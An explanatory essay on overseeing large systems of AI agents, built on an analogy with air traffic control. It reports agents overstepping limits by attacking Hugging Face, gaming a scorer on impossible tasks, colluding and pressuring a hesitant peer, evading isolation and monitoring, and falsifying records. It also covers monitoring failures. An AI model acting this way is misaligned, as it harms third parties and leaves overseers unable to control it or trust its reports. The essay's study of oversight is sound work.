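Unlike an aircraft, which takes a long time to build and carries a registration mark, an agent can start copies of itself in seconds. *How to Count AIs*, a legal article on liability, points out that agents have no bodies and can copy, split and merge. Even today, what people call one agent is often several instances running on different models.

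Agents that can copy themselves undermine admission control. Suppose the developer admits 20 agents and each starts four more. She now has 100 agents, and the number of pairs has risen from 190 to 4,950. At the opening example's rates, conflict work rises from under 8 minutes an hour to 198 minutes. Limits work better on something that copies have to share, such as a computing budget or claims on a resource. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving every running copy its own identity, linked to a named owner, because the model's name is the same for every copy.

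### Hidden positions and unwilling pilots

Radar can show a controller where an aircraft is even if its crew reports nothing, but an overseer of agents usually knows only what the agents report and what the software around them records.

Pilots also share the risk of a collision, so most follow separation rules willingly. Some private pilots evaded the limits after the 1981 strike, but they still had reason to avoid other aircraft. An agent risks nothing comparable when it breaks a rule, and its training may have rewarded it for scoring well in ways nobody intended. Reid and colleagues warn that monitoring can even push agents to communicate in code if being monitored conflicts with their objectives. Rules that depend on agents' own declarations and escalations are the most vulnerable to such evasion.

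### July 2026: agents that were isolated only on paper

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research.

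Most of the agents that looked for a way around the rules had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. The agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer mark these tasks as solved anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

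AI agents' goals spread from one to another. METR found that agents recognised an attack as outside their assigned tasks but joined in, partly because they were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents already communicating before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. OpenAI describes one agent that stopped because it thought an action was unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Some agents did refuse to take part.

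The agents also developed a rough form of traffic management. They had words for holding, stopping and vetoing an action and for owning a piece of work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. These arrangements sometimes failed, but they helped the agents avoid conflicts. An overseer who judged the system by its number of conflicts might have thought it was improving.

A controller can see within minutes that an aircraft has left its route, but OpenAI learned that its agents had breached Hugging Face only a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company had some warning. Agents had first left messages for each other during training in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how significant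 it was. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating again.

Software that monitors agents' written reasoning was already running on much of OpenAI's other work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

Dividing agents reduces oversight work because nobody has to watch for interactions between agents that can't interact. If 1,200 agents can all communicate, there are 719,400 pairs to watch, compared with none if every agent is isolated. The division therefore reduces workload safely only if it holds in practice, and someone has to keep testing it. OpenAI is now investing in automated tests that use its own models to probe the boundaries. An organisation could also plant a harmless marker in one group's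 workspace and check whether it turns up in another's.

Agents that are allowed to communicate in one setting may also do so in another where they are meant to be isolated. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication came from training in which agents were supposed to work as a team. A company that uses one model for both team and solo work can't rely on it not to communicate when told to work alone.

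The incident doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. The main model was internal, and OpenAI had reduced its safeguards to measure what it could do. In a later test, the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT customers cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases.

### What agents allow that aircraft do not

Some differences make agents easier to oversee. Software can stop a hundred agents within seconds, but this helps only once someone knows there is a reason to. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The July agents exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average, so they could exchange a few hundred in that time. OpenAI says it eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

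An organisation can also undo some of what its agents have done by saving checkpoints during a long task and returning to the last good one. Air traffic controllers can't reverse aircraft movements in this way. Checkpoints make it safer to let agents act without approval, as long as everything the agents change stays within the organisation's control.

Handoffs between AI agents can also be more complete than those between controllers. A controller going off shift can describe the traffic to a colleague but can't transfer their whole mental picture of it. Reid and colleagues found that some customer-service systems pass the entire original context to the next agent, which leaves little room for misunderstanding.

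**Logs.** Software can record every message, action and intermediate result, and often the model's written reasoning, but reading a complete log takes a long time. At 30 seconds each, the July messages would take one person more than 580 hours. The three researchers METR sent to OpenAI for six days had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Agents had also falsified records in about 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. The falsifications METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out others that were harder to detect. An audit that traces work through the logs therefore needs records that agents can't alter.

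Even with an accurate log, investigators may not find a culprit, because harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable. Agents' written reasoning may also become less useful. Reid and colleagues consider it somewhat lucky that today's agents reason in language people can read, and warn that training for better performance could change this.

An organisation can rehearse with the same team of agents many times before giving it real work, while an aviation authority can't repeat a real day's traffic. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed environment with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then gradually adding more. Testers can also remove an agent, corrupt a result or supply contradictory answers to see whether the rest of the team recovers.

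Rehearsals need many runs because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. If a dangerous interaction occurs in one run in 100, testers need about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Running hundreds of agents that many times is expensive. A simplified test environment may also leave out the conditions that would have caused the problem. The July incident began in a test, so a rehearsal with capable agents needs its own containment and monitoring.

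### Who is in charge when agents have different owners?

All these advantages are strongest when one organisation controls every agent. Once an agent has sent money or personal data to another company, its owner can't retrieve them without that company's help or a legal process. Reid and colleagues therefore distinguish three tiers of governance, according to the rules that any two agents in a system have in common:

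| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example | What one organisation can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation, for all the agents | A company's own IT help-desk agents | Stop any agent, and undo whatever is still under its control |
| Federated | Several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all use | Coding agents from many contributors to one open-source project | Stop its own agents, but rely on others to investigate or reverse the rest |
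| Open | No central authority | An agent dealing with unknown agents on the internet | Stop its own agents, verify what it can and refuse the rest |

Aircraft pass from one authority to another at a published boundary, with a handoff, but an organisation can move between tiers without noticing. For example, if the online shop builds an agent to serve human customers and a customer sends an agent instead, the shop's system now includes an agent that the shop doesn't govern.

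Reid and colleagues compare the federated tier to international aviation. A flight from Sydney to Singapore involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is routine because both countries follow a framework set by ICAO. The comparison works well for shared message formats, identities and dispute procedures. It works less well for enforcement, because ICAO's members are governments that can license pilots, inspect aircraft and close their airspace. A company that joins an agent platform has no such powers over the other members.

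The open tier has no good counterpart in aviation. Even over the high seas, ICAO's rules apply and countries agree on whose controllers handle each area. Drone companies near Dallas can coordinate without a controller partly because the FAA approved the arrangement and can withdraw its approval.

Conflicts between organisations could add heavily to people's workload even if they are rare. In the opening example with 100 agents, conflict work would rise from 198 minutes an hour to about 485 if one in 20 conflicts involved another company and took two hours of calls and emails. Grouping agents within one company would not reduce these conflicts unless it also limited which agents could deal with outsiders.

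It may also be unclear who has the right to settle such a conflict. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that current technical standards can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but can't establish who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. Rules that one company writes for its own agents don't settle these questions either. Courts can settle them, but slowly. For example, California didn't sue OpenAI until November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face incident.

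*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes an independent register that ties each agent to a responsible person or company, much as a registration mark ties an aircraft to its owner. Software would check an agent's authority each time the agent acted, and revoking that authority would stop the agent. This could save overseers some of the work of tracing who is behind an agent. But it would do little about agents whose owners never register them, and the proposal lacks empirical tests.

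### Article 14 and systems of many agents

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, which providers must design so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, guard against automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Oversight must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, so the article doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Management by exception can therefore be compatible with it, provided the exceptions reach someone who can deal with them.

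The fit with many agents is less clear. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the Act deliberately regulates AI systems and has no legal category for agents, which leaves doubt about whether a lead agent and 99 others are one system or a hundred. A single stop button could look sufficient if they count as one, even if nobody could follow the interactions between the agents. If they count as a hundred, each agent could meet the requirements while the combination was impossible to oversee. When the agents come from several companies, each provider could comply for its own product while nobody took responsibility for the interactions.

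The Act also classifies systems by their use rather than by how much oversight they need. A team of agents that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk, while a team that writes software usually doesn't, even if it creates far more work for its overseers.

More detailed rules could settle some of these questions. European standards bodies are drafting a standard on human oversight, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that it will have to address the gap that opens when a system takes many steps by itself. The standards bodies aimed to finish their work by the end of 2026. By early that year, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This condition is hard for a group of agents to meet, because their shared habits can change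 even when no one has altered the models.

Nothing in Article 14 sets a maximum number of agents or escalations per person, so each organisation still has to find its own limit.

### Should safety come from the agents or from their surroundings?

Air traffic management trains pilots carefully and also shapes the conditions in which they all fly. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) argues for a similar balance with AI agents. In its hypothetical example, 100 fishing boats receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten carry on and come home with a catch. If the ten suffer no consequences, fewer boats may turn back next time. Similarly, well-behaved agents could lose out to agents that ignore the rules.

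Bariach and Law argue that aligning each agent with human values isn't enough, because individually aligned agents may still behave badly as a group and no shared environment will contain only aligned agents. Laws, reputations and social norms restrain people, but so far agents have few such restraints. Bariach and Law still consider it essential to train safe agents, but they want developers to invest as seriously in the conditions and incentives under which agents interact.

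A simple calculation shows what incentives would have to do. If breaking a rule gains *g*, the chance of being caught is *p* and the penalty is *F*, breaking the rule doesn't pay when

p·F > g

To deter a boat that stands to gain £1,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, a fine must exceed £10,000. Agents that can copy themselves or disappear are harder to catch, and Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability don't deter them. The penalty would have to fall on an agent's owner, or the environment would have to block the action.

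The pricing agents that matched each other's prices support the first of Bariach and Law's reasons, because each was only following its instruction to maximise profit. The July incident is less clear-cut. OpenAI's customer software and instructions made the same kind of misconduct much rarer, which suggests an agent's surroundings matter. But some agents refused to join the attack despite being in the same environment as the rest, so their individual dispositions mattered too.

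One objection is that if agents are capable enough to break through the controls, the environment is only as safe as the agents. Enforcement can even encourage evasion. Many of the July agents already had an answer that the scorer would have accepted, but they kept going because they believed, wrongly according to OpenAI, that the scorer also checked how they had found it.

It may also be too late to design the whole environment. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) classifies economies of agents by whether people planned them and how separate they are from the human economy. Controlled airspace is planned, and aircraft need clearance to enter most of it. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, on the current course, a vast agent economy will emerge spontaneously and be highly open to the human one. A company can still plan the environment for its own agents, but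 its rules will not cover most of the other agents they may meet.

The comparison also breaks down over who would be in charge. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, whom Bariach and Law discuss, thought that people could escape constant strife by submitting to a single sovereign. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He prefers to divide powers among institutions, as in markets, where an exchange can halt trading, a regulator can investigate and a court can award compensation. He proposes testing an arrangement by whether someone harmed by the combined actions of many agents can reach a person with the authority to put it right. An arrangement that passed this test would need its own overseers, and their workload would grow with the number of disputes.
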